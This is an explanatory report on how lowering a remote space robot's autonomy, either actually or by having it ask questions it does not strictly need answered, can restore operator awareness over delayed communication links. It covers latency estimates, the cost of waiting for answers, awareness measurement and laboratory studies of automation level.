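# Lowering robot autonomy to restore operator awareness over slow communication links

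## Why distant operators lose track of capable robots

Robots that work far from the people responsible for them, such as on a space station or another planet, do much of their work without step-by-step instructions. This saves the operator effort, but an operator who gives few instructions may have little idea what the robot is doing, and a slow communication link makes it harder to find out. One remedy proposed in human-robot interaction research is to lower the robot's autonomy for a while, or to have the robot behave as if its autonomy were lower, so that the operator has to think about the robot's situation.

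A rehearsal aboard the International Space Station in April 2021 illustrates the problem. Bumble, one of the station's free-flying Astrobee robots, responded to a simulated alarm for high carbon dioxide. According to NASA's *Meet ISAAC, Integrating Robots with the Space Stations of the Future*, it flew to a spot that stood in for an air vent, used computer vision to detect a printed picture of an astronaut's sock blocking the vent, and called for help. In a fuller version of the scenario, a second robot with an arm would have cleared the vent, but none was available on the station, according to NASA's *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)*. In its next test, Bumble bumped into stray cables, handled simulated breaks in contact, and finished its survey with some help from ground operators.

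Seven people lived aboard at the time, and any of them could have removed a real sock, but NASA was rehearsing for places with no crew to do so. It developed ISAAC, the software under test, mainly for Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. In *ISAAC*, Smith, Bualat and colleagues expected that Gateway might at first have a crew for only six weeks a year. Suppose the alarm sounds while Gateway has no crew. The operator on Earth has spent the past two hours on a cargo schedule, because the robot's inspections rarely need attention. The robot now reports an obstruction it cannot clear, and the operator has to choose between sending a second robot, shutting down a fan and waiting. To choose well, they need to know where the robot is, whether the air readings are getting worse and what the robot has already tried, but they have not been following any of this.

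Gateway may never fly. NASA announced in March 2026 that it intended to pause the station in its current form and build a base on the lunar surface. By August, Gateway technology had a new use in demonstration missions for that base, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). Operators will face the same problem even without Gateway, because equipment that arrives on the Moon or Mars ahead of its crew will also have to run for long periods with nobody there.

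### Awareness, autonomy and the loop

The operator in the example lacks situation awareness, or awareness for short. The usual definition, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and foreseeing what comes next (level 3). In *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, Jetter, Raule and colleagues illustrate the levels with a rover on another planet. At level 1, the operator notices the wheel-slip reading and a battery at 20%. At level 2, the operator realises that the rover is on a slope and losing traction, perhaps in soft sand. At level 3, the operator works out whether the rover will get stuck if it keeps going, and whether the battery will last through the next drive.

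The higher levels of awareness depend on the lower ones, so an operator who never noticed the slip will not foresee that the rover will get stuck. But an operator can read every number on a display and still not understand what they mean together. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, therefore doubt that a robot's ordinary status updates are enough, since these may raise only level 1.

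A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it does without a person. It can be described more precisely by who performs each of four functions: monitoring the state of the task, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. In the 2021 rehearsal, the machines did the monitoring and planned and flew the inspection, but the blocked vent was a new problem, and people did everything after its discovery. A single number for autonomy can be misleading because a robot that carries out the operator's choice and a robot that chooses an option for the operator to carry out may do about the same share of the work but leave the operator knowing different things.

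An operator who has only been watching automation is slow to notice and handle its failures, a problem researchers call being out of the loop. Attention drifts when nothing requires a response, and a person who made none of the recent decisions does not know the reasons for the current situation. Roy and colleagues describe earlier research as pointing to a trade-off. Highly autonomous robots can improve performance and reduce workload, the mental demand that a task puts on the operator, because they require fewer responses, but without interaction they can also reduce the operator's awareness. Too much workload is also harmful, because performance breaks down quickly once a task exceeds what a person can handle. An operator can therefore lose track of a robot by having too little to do with it or too much to do elsewhere, and the operator with the cargo schedule has both problems.

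### Delay, bandwidth and lost contact

Latency is the delay on a communication link. Papers report it as either one-way or round-trip, so anyone comparing figures has to check which. An operator experiences the round-trip delay, which is the time between sending a command and seeing its first effect.

Part of any delay is the travel time of light, which engineers cannot shorten. For the space station, about 400 kilometres up, this time is tiny, but ground controllers who move the station's large robotic arm face a latency of roughly 3 to 10 seconds. In *Space Telerobotics*, Fong, Rochlis Zumbado and colleagues (2013) attribute this latency to the processing of commands and telemetry, the status data sent back. Signals relayed through satellites in high orbits also travel much further than the straight line to the station.

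Communication with the Moon also takes longer than the distance alone requires. The Moon is up to about 400,000 kilometres away, according to Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Why Moon and Mars?*, so light needs some 2.7 seconds to get there and back. Apollo crews worked with a delay of about 3 seconds. For Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) expect a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. They attribute the increase to the Deep Space Network, the ground antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Estimates differ, and the NASA laboratory study *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* uses one-way delays of 4 to 12 seconds, which would make the round trip 8 to 24 seconds.

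At Mars, distance accounts for most of the communication delay. Glaze and colleagues give a one-way delay of 4 to 24 minutes. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the distance from Earth along four possible missions and found a maximum one-way delay of about 22 minutes, or 44 minutes for a question and its answer. The difference between the two maximums hardly matters to an operator.

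| Where the robot is | Light alone, round trip | Delay in practice, round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | a few thousandths of a second | a few tenths of a second to several seconds |
| Moon | about 2.7 seconds | 5 to 14 seconds in most estimates |
| Mars | roughly 8 to 44 minutes | nearly the same as light alone |

Delay is easy to confuse with low bandwidth and lost contact. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, which Fong and colleagues put at a few hundred to a few million bits for conventional space links. Lost contact means that nothing gets through, for instance because a planet is in the way. An operator sees an old picture on a delayed link, a sparse picture on a low-bandwidth link, and no picture when contact is lost.

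Fixing one defect in a communication link can make another worse. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals, and McBrayer and colleagues expect each crewed Mars mission to go through one outage of two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft stationed far ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could pass messages around the Sun, but the detour would add about five minutes to the one-way delay. The kind of defect also matters when a robot asks its operator a question. Even a very low-bandwidth link can carry a line of text, but on a delayed link the robot still waits a full round trip for the answer, and during an outage it gets no answer.

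### Why engineers answer delay with autonomy

The picture on the operator's screen is out of date by the time the signal took to arrive, and a command takes equally long to reach the robot. The command therefore takes effect a full round trip after the scene the operator was looking at. With a lunar round trip of 14 seconds, a robot moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 1.4 metres in that time. At Mars, the round trip can take as much as 44 minutes.

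Operators can't control a robot by joystick over a link with long delays. Fong and colleagues put the maximum delay for direct control with force feedback and live stereo video at about 25 milliseconds. For longer delays, engineers use supervisory control, in which the operator sends commands from time to time and intervenes only when necessary. Ground controllers of the space station's arm may run only automatic sequences, and only when they can predict reliable contact. Mars rovers receive carefully checked sequences of commands and then work for long periods without contact with the control room.

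Parisi and colleagues describe a similar shift on crewed missions. During Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut to get them down before they snagged. With a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds, such a warning might come too late. No mission has flown with such delays, so Parisi and colleagues call their estimates notional. They estimate that controllers begin to lose effective oversight at 5 to 10 seconds and can no longer manage the vehicle continuously at around 10 minutes. The crew then takes over the work, which on an empty station would have to pass to software and robots.

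There are good reasons to give a distant robot more autonomy, but doing so turns the operator into a watcher. Those who command the station's arm from the ground make no inputs while it moves, but Fong and colleagues stress that they must stay vigilant and aware throughout. Delay makes this harder, because an operator who has fallen behind must wait a full round trip for each new camera view. It also strains level 3 in particular, since the operator has to predict the situation 2*d* ahead just to give a sensible order. *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*, by Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, starts from this difficulty. Parisi and colleagues quote a lesson from NASA's rehearsals on Earth that awareness at the two ends of a delayed link "can and will diverge rapidly in dynamic situations".

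Engineers took the operator out of moment-to-moment control because of the communication delay, so lowering the robot's autonomy brings back the waiting. Whether the gain in awareness justifies the wait depends a good deal on how the autonomy is lowered.

### Actual and performed reductions

An actual reduction in autonomy gives the operator back real control or decisions. For example, a robot at a blocked vent might stop and let the operator steer it, or list several repairs and be unable to proceed until the operator picks one. Performative autonomy is Roy and colleagues' term for a robot that behaves as if it were less autonomous than it is, usually by asking questions it does not need answered. It asks them so that the operator will think about its situation.

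Roy and colleagues rank six ways a robot can handle a decision in dialogue, but four terms are enough to follow most of the evidence. With a selection question, which the papers call low performed autonomy, the robot offers several options, such as three places to put down a bag, and the operator chooses. With a confirmation question, or medium performed autonomy, the robot proposes one place and asks yes or no. In an announcement, the robot tells the operator what it will do and gives no chance to veto it. In silent action, the robot acts without telling the operator.

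Actual and performed reductions in autonomy differ less than their names suggest. A robot that asks a needless question and then obeys the answer has briefly given the operator a real decision. Roy and colleagues define these questions as unnecessary so far as the robot is aware, so if the robot has misinterpreted its camera images, the question gives the operator a chance to catch the error. If nobody replies, a robot that has actually given up the decision is stuck, while one that is only performing the reduction could carry on by itself, which is a large advantage on a link with a 40-minute round trip.

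Maintaining an operator's awareness is also a different task from restoring it once lost. Its inventors present performative autonomy as a way to maintain awareness, with the robot asking occasional questions at important decisions so that the operator's attention doesn't drift. An operator who turns from a cargo schedule to a blocked vent needs to rebuild a picture of the situation quickly while the fault is already under way. Success at maintaining awareness is weak evidence of success at restoring it. To test restoration, an experimenter has to let awareness drop, then change the robot's autonomy and measure how fast and how fully the operator recovers.

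### How researchers measure awareness and workload

People are poor judges of what they have failed to notice, so researchers prefer to test awareness rather than ask people to rate it. In an awareness probe, they hide the display, ask a question about the task and score the answer against the true state. In the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unexpected moments and ask about all three levels of awareness. Roy and colleagues used a much shorter probe, blanking the screen every 100 seconds and asking which of three cargo berths had an obstacle in it. A blind guess would be right a third of the time, and the question mostly tests level 1, although the team hopes to improve the deeper levels. They list the brevity of their measures as a key limitation.

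Researchers mostly measure workload with self-ratings. On the standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, sometimes weighted toward those the person considers most important. Roy and colleagues again chose a shorter measure, a single rating from 1 to 5 every 50 seconds, to avoid distracting people from the task. Self-ratings miss any extra mental effort that a person does not notice.

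Several of the experiments report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times as probable the data are under a model in which an effect exists as under one in which it does not. By convention, values above 3 count as evidence for the effect and values below one third as evidence against it. Values in between are inconclusive, so they are not evidence that the effect is absent.

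In their first experiment, Roy and colleagues tested whether the robot's way of communicating changed people's ratings of their workload. The Bayes factor was 0.04, which means the data were about 25 times (1/0.04) more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The probability of an effect also depends on how likely one thought it was beforehand. A reader who started at even odds would now put it at about 4%. One who had thought an effect four times as likely as not would now have odds of 4 × 0.04, or 0.16 to 1, which is a chance of about 14%.

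## Theory of what a question gains and what it costs

Lowering a robot's autonomy is meant to re-engage an operator who has fallen out of the loop through passive monitoring. Status updates may not be enough to do this, but a question from the robot is harder to ignore. To choose between sending a second robot and shutting down a fan, for example, the operator has to find out what the robot has seen, understand what the air readings mean and predict what each choice would do, so a single decision can exercise all three levels of awareness.

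*Worth the Wait* (2023), by Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues, argues that a question briefly distracts the operator but forces them to engage with the robot's task, since they could not otherwise give a sensible answer. To keep workload down, Roy and colleagues would have the robot ask only at important decisions. They expected the effort of answering to pass quickly and the awareness to last longer. They called this an intuition and tested it in experiments.

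The link between passive monitoring and lost awareness comes from earlier laboratory research. Much of the rest of the theory began as assumption, including the idea that a question makes the operator think. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight people drive a robot that sometimes asked for help. When the robot stopped because of a supposed rise in temperature, it asked what its safety limit should be. One driver, an executive recruiter, answered, "I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." The robot could use her answer, but she probably learned very little about its temperature.

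The claim that questions work better than statements is also an assumption. A question that lists three ways to deal with a blocked vent also reveals that the vent is blocked. If the operator's awareness then improves, the cause could be making the decision or learning about the blockage. Roy and colleagues compared questions with silence, which cannot separate these two causes, and they acknowledge that they did not test this. When Sousa Silva and colleagues later compared questions with announcements over a delayed link, they found no difference in awareness.

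No one knows how often a robot should ask questions. Roy and colleagues expect more frequent questions to increase both the operator's awareness and workload. Their simulated robot met a blocked cargo berth every 80 seconds, which is frequent for a machine that might work alone for days. If the benefit of a question fades within ten minutes, a robot that asks once an hour leaves its operator poorly informed for most of that hour. The benefit may also be narrow, since an operator who has just thought hard about a cargo berth may still not know the state of the battery.

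### Six levels of performed autonomy

Roy and colleagues count a question as performative autonomy only if its sole purpose is to maintain the operator's awareness, so a robot that asks for help because dust has covered its camera doesn't qualify. The term is applied a little more loosely in practice. Tom Williams, who leads the research group behind the idea, told Mines Newsroom in *Improving the human-robot relationship, one successful conversation at a time* that a robot might ask for permission it doesn't need "in order to build trust and rapport".

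The six levels concern only dialogue. Each corresponds to a type of speech act, an action performed by speaking, such as suggesting or asking. The examples below illustrate the levels with a robot at a blocked vent.

| Level | What the robot does | Speech act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (silent action) | Chooses and acts without a proposal | None | No message |
| 5 (announcement) | Proposes and selects one option, with no chance of a veto | Request or command | "I am now going to shut down the fan." |
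| 4 | Proposes and selects one option, with a chance of a veto | Statement | "I will shut down the fan in ten minutes unless you object." |
| 3 | Proposes one option | Suggestion | "We could shut down the fan." |
| 2 (confirmation question) | Asks the operator to confirm one option | Yes/no question | "Can I shut down the fan?" |
| 1 (selection question) | Asks the operator to choose among several options | Open question | "Should I shut down the fan, call the second robot or wait?" |

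A message's grammar is a poor guide to its level. Roy and colleagues pair announcements with requests and commands, yet the announcements in the later experiments are plain statements, such as "I am now going to collect orange resources." The operator's power over the decision separates the levels more reliably. At levels 5 and 6 the operator has none, at level 4 they can stop the robot, and at levels 1 and 2 the robot waits for them. A suggestion at level 3 leaves open what happens if nobody replies, which matters a good deal on a slow link.

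Roy and colleagues tested levels 1, 2 and 6, while the two delay experiments by Sousa Silva and colleagues tested levels 1, 2 and 5. All three papers call their most autonomous condition "high" performed autonomy, but in that condition the robot is silent in Roy and colleagues' paper and makes an announcement in the other two. None tested level 4, where the operator can intervene but the robot does not need a reply.

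A robot can change its level of performed autonomy from one sentence to the next without changing control mode. This makes the approach simpler than most adaptive automation, in which a system changes its autonomy during the work to suit the situation. Designers of adaptive automation typically raise autonomy to relieve a busy operator. Roy and colleagues describe their approach as the inverse, because the robot lowers its autonomy to protect the operator's awareness, and does so rarely enough not to affect workload.

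When an operator is absorbed in a cargo schedule, adaptive automation would have the robot take on more of the work, while performative autonomy would have it ask a question. Asking makes sense if the operator has attention to spare but is directing it elsewhere. If the schedule already takes all their attention, the question will either go unanswered or pull them away from something that may be more urgent. A robot therefore needs a way to decide when to ask. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) evaluated one in *Collabor-Action! Evaluating an adaptive model of robot performative autonomy for human-robot collaboration*.

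### Collaborative control

Robots consulted their operators well before anyone proposed performative autonomy. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) described a way of driving remote vehicles in which the robot works as a peer and makes requests of the human. The robot treats the human as another limited and imprecise source of information, much like a noisy sensor. Fong's thesis, also titled *Collaborative Control*, lists planetary rovers and the operation of several vehicles at once as suitable applications.

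Under collaborative control, a robot asks the operator a question because it lacks something it needs, such as a reliable judgement of whether it can drive through a gap. Under performative autonomy, the robot still asks questions, but mainly to restore the operator's awareness rather than to get the answers.

In the 2003 study, eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory from a handheld computer, while a researcher kept asking them why they did what they did. To provoke questions from the robot, the team fed it false sensor readings and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall its motors. Fong and colleagues concluded that the dialogue helped novices in particular to understand the robot's problems. More experienced users tired of answering the robot's questions, but also found the dialogue useful for staying aware of what the system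 was doing.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the causal argument. Fong and colleagues did not measure awareness or include a robot that asked no questions, and they called for controlled experiments. They also saw that questions could interrupt the driver. A small light blinked when the robot had a question, and the driver had to stop driving to read it and reply. Some drivers put this off for long periods while they steered through clutter. Others stopped to answer as soon as the light blinked, even when this hurt the task.

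### Moving and waiting

The time lost to a question over a slow link resembles the time lost in a 1960s experiment by Ferrell, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which people operated a simple remote manipulator with a delay. They made each move without feedback, then waited to see its result before making the next one. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from the length of the delay, the time the task took without it and the number of separate moves.

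Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, so it could move and turn in every direction. Black created the delay by threading one videotape through two recorders, so that the second played each image 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Like Ferrell's operators, they moved and waited, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay.

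Completion time in Black's experiment rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay hurt final positioning most, where people needed to check their work most often. The factor of ten is not a general rule, because the experiment had only three operators and, as Black notes, a different delay would have given a different factor. The more useful result is that the added time depends on how often someone has to stop and wait for information. When a robot stops to ask a question, the roles are reversed and the robot waits for the person.

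### The price of waiting for an answer

Suppose the robot does nothing until it has its answer. The question takes the one-way delay, *d*, to reach the operator. The operator takes a time *r* to respond, and the answer takes another *d* to travel back. Each question therefore adds 2*d* + *r* to the task time, and *n* questions add *n*(2*d* + *r*).

Suppose a task has six questions and the operator answers each in 10 seconds, close to the 8.7-second average for answering selection questions in Roy and colleagues' second experiment.

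| Link | Round trip (2*d*) | Cost of one question | Cost of six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Space station, typical of arm control | 6 seconds | 16 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| Moon, long estimate | 14 seconds | 24 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Mars, near its closest | 8 minutes | 8 minutes 10 seconds | 49 minutes |
| Mars, near its farthest | 44 minutes | 44 minutes 10 seconds | 4 hours 25 minutes |

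On the lunar link, the operator's thinking takes 10 of the 24 seconds, so a question that is quicker to answer saves a worthwhile share of the time. When Mars is at its farthest, the same 10 seconds are less than half a percent of the total time. A designer can then save much time only by having the robot ask fewer questions or by not making it wait for answers.

The response time in this example is a low estimate, because it comes from people who were watching the robot. An operator busy with a cargo schedule might take five minutes to notice a question. Over the lunar link, six questions would then take about 31 minutes, with less than a minute and a half of that due to the link. On lunar missions, the operator's inattention, which the questions are meant to correct, can therefore cause more delay than the distance.

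Confirmation questions take extra time. Roy and colleagues' participants took 15.9 seconds on average to deal with them when the robot's proposals were sometimes wrong. The team suggests that people first had to work out the best option themselves and then compare it with the robot's. Operators who rejected a proposal also got a follow-up question about which option they preferred, which would require a second round trip over a slow link. If operators reject a fraction *p* of the proposals, and each reply takes *r*, a confirmation question takes (1 + *p*)(2*d* + *r*) on average. With one proposal in five rejected and Mars at its farthest, the follow-up questions add an average of nearly nine minutes per confirmation question. The robot can avoid the second trip by inviting the operator to name an alternative in the same reply as the "no".

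An exchange can also contain more pauses than the formula allows for. In *Worth the Wait*, a nominal delay of 10 seconds meant 10 seconds for the robot to send its message, 10 to process the reply and reposition itself, and 10 more before it resumed work. The delay was therefore more like a 30-second round trip, plus the time the robot stood idle while the player thought.

### Working while the question travels

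While it waits, a robot can do other useful work that does not depend on the answer. If this work lasts for a time *w*, the robot is idle only for the part of 2*d* + *r* that exceeds *w*. With a minute of such work, it would not be idle at all during the 24-second wait over the lunar link. At Mars's farthest, 20 minutes of other work would still leave it idle for 24 minutes and 10 seconds.

In *Forming Human-Robot Teams Across Time and Space* (2012), Hambuchen, Burridge and colleagues describe an interface they built to let a remote operator queue commands, so that the robot always had its next task waiting. In a 2010 field test in Arizona, an operator used it to drive a prototype crew vehicle 8.7 kilometres in 8.65 hours, with a round-trip delay of 10 seconds and waypoints roughly 50 metres apart. The team estimated that the drive would have taken 12 hours if the vehicle had stopped at every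 waypoint for a new command.

The team's estimate fits the formula. A drive of 8.7 kilometres with a stop every 50 metres has about 174 stops. Each adds 10 seconds of delay and the 60 seconds that the team assumed for planning the next leg, for a total of about 3.4 hours. The link accounts for only 29 minutes of this. Most of the calculated saving comes from letting the operator plan while the vehicle drives, which would be worth doing even without a delay. The 12 hours are only a calculation, because nobody repeated the drive with the stops.

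Queues worked less well when the next step depended on what the last one revealed. One robot in the 2007 tests accepted only commands relative to its own position, and small heading errors built up so quickly that the operator had to send one command at a time. Another operator went back to making small moves and waiting after each one to dock a vehicle with a charging station. In 2011, with a round-trip delay of 100 seconds, geologists could queue drives but not camera movements, because they did not know where to point the camera until they saw the last picture.

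The same limit applies to questions. While it waits for an answer, a robot at a blocked vent could photograph the area or inspect the next vent, but it could not start a repair that the operator might reject. A robot that asks a question for its effect on the operator already has a plan, so it could also start on that plan straight away. If the operator then disagrees, the robot has to undo the work. If it cannot, the question only informed the operator of the plan.

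### How long a veto must stay open

Level 4, in which the robot states its plan and carries on unless the operator objects, seems to suit a slow link if the objection can arrive in time. The operator learns of the plan *d* after the robot announces it, decides after *d* + *r*, and stops the robot after 2*d* + *r*. The robot must wait longer than 2*d* + *r* before acting. If it waits less than 2*d*, even an instant objection will arrive too late. A one-minute window would work for an attentive operator on the lunar link, but at Mars it would close before any objection could arrive.

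The calculation also needs a response time longer than the average, because the average would exclude everyone who is slower. In Fong and colleagues' study, some questions expired before the drivers noticed them, even though they were only controlling a robot in a laboratory. When the recruiter learned that she had missed several questions, she said she would have answered at once if she had seen the light.

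A veto can take longer than a confirmation question. A robot that asks for confirmation can start as soon as it receives a "yes", but one that offers a veto has to wait for the whole window to pass, even if the operator agreed immediately. The advantage of a veto is that the robot doesn't get stuck if no answer comes. But the robot cannot distinguish consent from a lost message, so during an outage it would carry out every plan it announced. Designers could limit vetoes to actions that are safe without supervision, or have the robot wait for an automatic receipt before starting the veto window.

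### Old pictures and absent operators

Besides delaying the robot, asking a question means that the robot acts on an answer based on information that is 2*d* + *r* old. As a simple model, suppose something relevant to the decision changes at random moments, on average once every period *T*. The chance that nothing has changed by the time the answer arrives is then *e* raised to the power −(2*d* + *r*)/*T*. If changes come once an hour on average, the information behind the answer to a 24-second lunar question is still correct more than 99% of the time. With Mars at its farthest, this falls to about 48%.

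A blocked vent in an empty station may stay blocked for days, in which case the operator's answer should still apply after a 44-minute wait. If carbon dioxide is rising, the operator would have to estimate how high it will be by the time the robot can act. Hambuchen and colleagues eased this problem for driving with a simulation that showed where the vehicle would be after carrying out every command already sent. The operator could then plan from the predicted position instead of the last reported one. The simulation covered only driving and did not model how an arm would handle objects.

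Stale information affects the quality of the operator's answer more than it affects their engagement. Someone who thinks carefully about a 20-minute-old picture still learns how the parts of the situation relate. But a robot that asks a question just to engage the operator may get an answer worse than its own plan, because the robot has seen the last 44 minutes and the operator has not. It then has to follow bad advice or disregard an answer it asked for.

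Actually reducing a robot's autonomy has another weakness, because it makes the robot depend more on the operator's attention. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, plots a robot's effectiveness against how long the operator has neglected it. A robot under joystick control can be very effective with the operator's full attention, but its effectiveness collapses almost at once when the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot never becomes as effective, but its effectiveness stays level however long the operator ignores it. Robots that follow waypoints fall between the two. A robot's ability to stay effective without attention is called its neglect tolerance.

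Crandall and Goodrich point out that neglect is much like a communication delay. An operator who turns from one robot to another voluntarily adds a delay to the first robot's control loop. Over a long link, even the most attentive operator therefore neglects the robot, since a robot on Mars waits at least a full round-trip signal time for a response to anything new. In a mode with low neglect tolerance, the robot would spend nearly all its time at its lowest level of performance.

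The curve illustrates an idea and isn't based on measurements, and where it bends would depend on the robot and the task. Still, it gives a good reason to prefer performed reductions in autonomy to actual ones over long links, provided that the robot proceeds by itself if no answer comes within a reasonable time.

### Questions asked for effect

A robot that asks a question it could answer itself gives the impression that it needs help. One could object that this misleads the operator, and people do seem to believe the robot needs them. In *Worth the Wait*, participants rated how necessary their input had been on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.0 when the robot asked selection questions and 2.5 when it made announcements. *Toward RAPS* (2024) introduced a 15-item questionnaire on how autonomous a robot appears, covering its ability to sense, plan and act, to pursue a goal and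 to work without outside control. Scores on the questionnaire also shifted with the level of autonomy the robot acted out.

The participants were partly right, because the robots in these experiments stood idle until they had an answer and then followed it, so the work could not continue without human input. Their false impression was about what the robots could have done alone. An operator with this impression might supervise a robot more closely than necessary, hesitate to leave it alone in an emergency, or misjudge how urgent its questions are. The executive recruiter in Fong and colleagues' study tried to answer quickly because she assumed that a question from a robot was probably urgent.

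There is less evidence that questions damage trust. Sousa Silva and colleagues had people work with a robot over delays of up to 30 seconds. Participants considered the robot less autonomous when it asked questions, but they did not trust it less or think it less intelligent. The Bayes factor for an effect on trust was 0.098, so the data were about ten times more likely if the type of message made no difference to trust than if it did. However, the participants played three short games, and nobody told them partway through that the robot could have decided what to do without asking, whereas operators on a long mission would probably find out.

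Once they do, they may stop paying attention to the questions. Fong and colleagues' robot asked the same thing several times when its battery voltage fluctuated, and one engineering student began to ignore the blinking light because he assumed it signaled the same question again. He compared it to spam. Another driver ignored the robot until it refused to move without an answer. That robot had at least some use for the replies. A robot that asks without needing to could wear out its operator's patience faster, and the operator might then miss a question that matters.

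A robot can ask the operator about decisions it could make itself without deceiving them, provided the operator knows that it sometimes asks to keep them informed. People rely on similar conventions with one another. Roy and colleagues point out that "Could you bring me a wrench?" is literally a question about ability, yet everyone understands it as a request. Employees also check with a supervisor on decisions they could make themselves, and the supervisor usually understands why. Training could teach operators the robot's convention. Fong and colleagues recommended training for a related reason, after some of their drivers formed mistaken ideas about when the robot asked questions and what happened to those they left unanswered.

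Operators who are told that a robot's questions are meant to restore their awareness still have a good reason to think about their answers if the robot follows them and sometimes makes mistakes it does not detect. Their answers can then correct real mistakes. The robot in Roy and colleagues' second experiment, for example, misjudged some of the cargo berths while registering no uncertainty about what to do. Whether openly explained questions raise awareness as much as unexplained ones remains untested. Roy and colleagues asked their participants to help when the robot ostensibly required it, so the results come from people who had reason to believe that the robot needed help.

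The wording can also remove some of the pretence. "I plan to shut down the fan. Do you see a reason not to?" does not falsely suggest that the robot doesn't know what to do, while a neutral list of options hides the robot's preference. This favours confirmation questions, although Roy and colleagues found that these took longer to answer and did less for awareness when the robot made mistakes. They still think such questions might help operators judge how far to trust the robot, because a bad proposal exposes a fault in its perception or reasoning that a list of options would hide.

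## Laboratory studies of automation level without a delay

When a robot asks its operator a question, the operator makes one decision. Human factors researchers had long been testing a bigger change, in which a person takes back part of the work. Their experiments varied whether the person or the automation monitored, planned, chose and acted, so they tested actual reductions in autonomy. Because the experiments added no communication delay, they test the psychological claim, that lowering autonomy restores awareness, separately from the effects of waiting.

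### When the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, and then had the program fail. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. People who hand work to a machine may lose awareness because they become complacent, get less feedback, or shift from active to passive thinking. Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift to passive thinking was the most likely cause. The amount of control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

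If operators lose track because they get too little feedback, a better display should help and the robot can keep its autonomy, but if the cause is passivity, they need decisions to make.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied a situation closer to that of a distant operator. People used a simulated telerobot, a robot operated from a distance, to handle nuclear material at five levels of autonomy. Higher levels improved performance and lowered workload while the automation worked. When the researchers made it fail, people recovered best if they had been working at one of the lower, intermediate levels. Awareness tended to fall as autonomy rose.

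So the best level of automation for routine work was a poor one when something broke. Failures are hard to predict, so a designer usually can't run the robot at high autonomy and lower it just before one happens. The result favours keeping operators involved all along. It offers little evidence about lowering autonomy after a fault, when the operator has already lost track of the situation.

### When more autonomy improves awareness

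*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported nearly the opposite result, with higher awareness when the computer chose what to do. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), gives enough detail to see why.

Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Endsley and Kaber defined ten levels of autonomy by dividing four functions between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

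| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Understanding of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (manual control) | Person | Person | Person | Worse |
| 3 (batch processing) | Person | Person | Computer | Worse |
| 5 (decision support) | Both | Person | Computer | Worse |
| 7 (rigid system) | Computer | Person | Computer | Worse |
| 8 (automated decision making) | Both | Computer | Computer | Better |
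| 10 (full automation) | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better |

The experimenters measured awareness with SAGAT, freezing the simulation three times per trial. Only level 2 awareness, understanding, differed significantly. When students did not have to make the selection alone, they better understood which boxes mattered most and how far they had got with them. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had to monitor, devise strategies and select had too little time left to take in the boxes.

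The result for level 7 fits poorly with the idea behind performative autonomy. At this level the computer lists the options, the person picks one and the computer carries it out, which is the same division of labour as in a selection question, yet understanding was among the poorer results. This does not refute the idea, because a robot that asks only occasionally would put far less pressure on its operator than a screen full of moving boxes. But it does show that choosing among a machine's options does not guarantee understanding of the situation. The evidence for any single level is also thin, since each student did two awareness trials, making 60 across ten levels, or about six per level.

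In two other trials, the computer abruptly handed all control to the student for a minute at a time. Recovery was worst after levels 3 and 8, where students could queue boxes for the computer to process later. Kaber and Endsley think these students were looking ahead to future boxes and missed what was happening in front of them. At level 8, students understood the task comparatively well but still recovered badly, so an experimenter who measured only awareness or only recovery would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that level.

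Workload is the most plausible reason the experiments conflict. The boxes kept the students busy throughout, so when the computer took over the selection, they had nothing to do with the freed time but look at the screen. The computer's choices may also have shown them which boxes were important. Someone supervising a reliable machine on an easy job also has spare time, but may not use it to monitor the machine.

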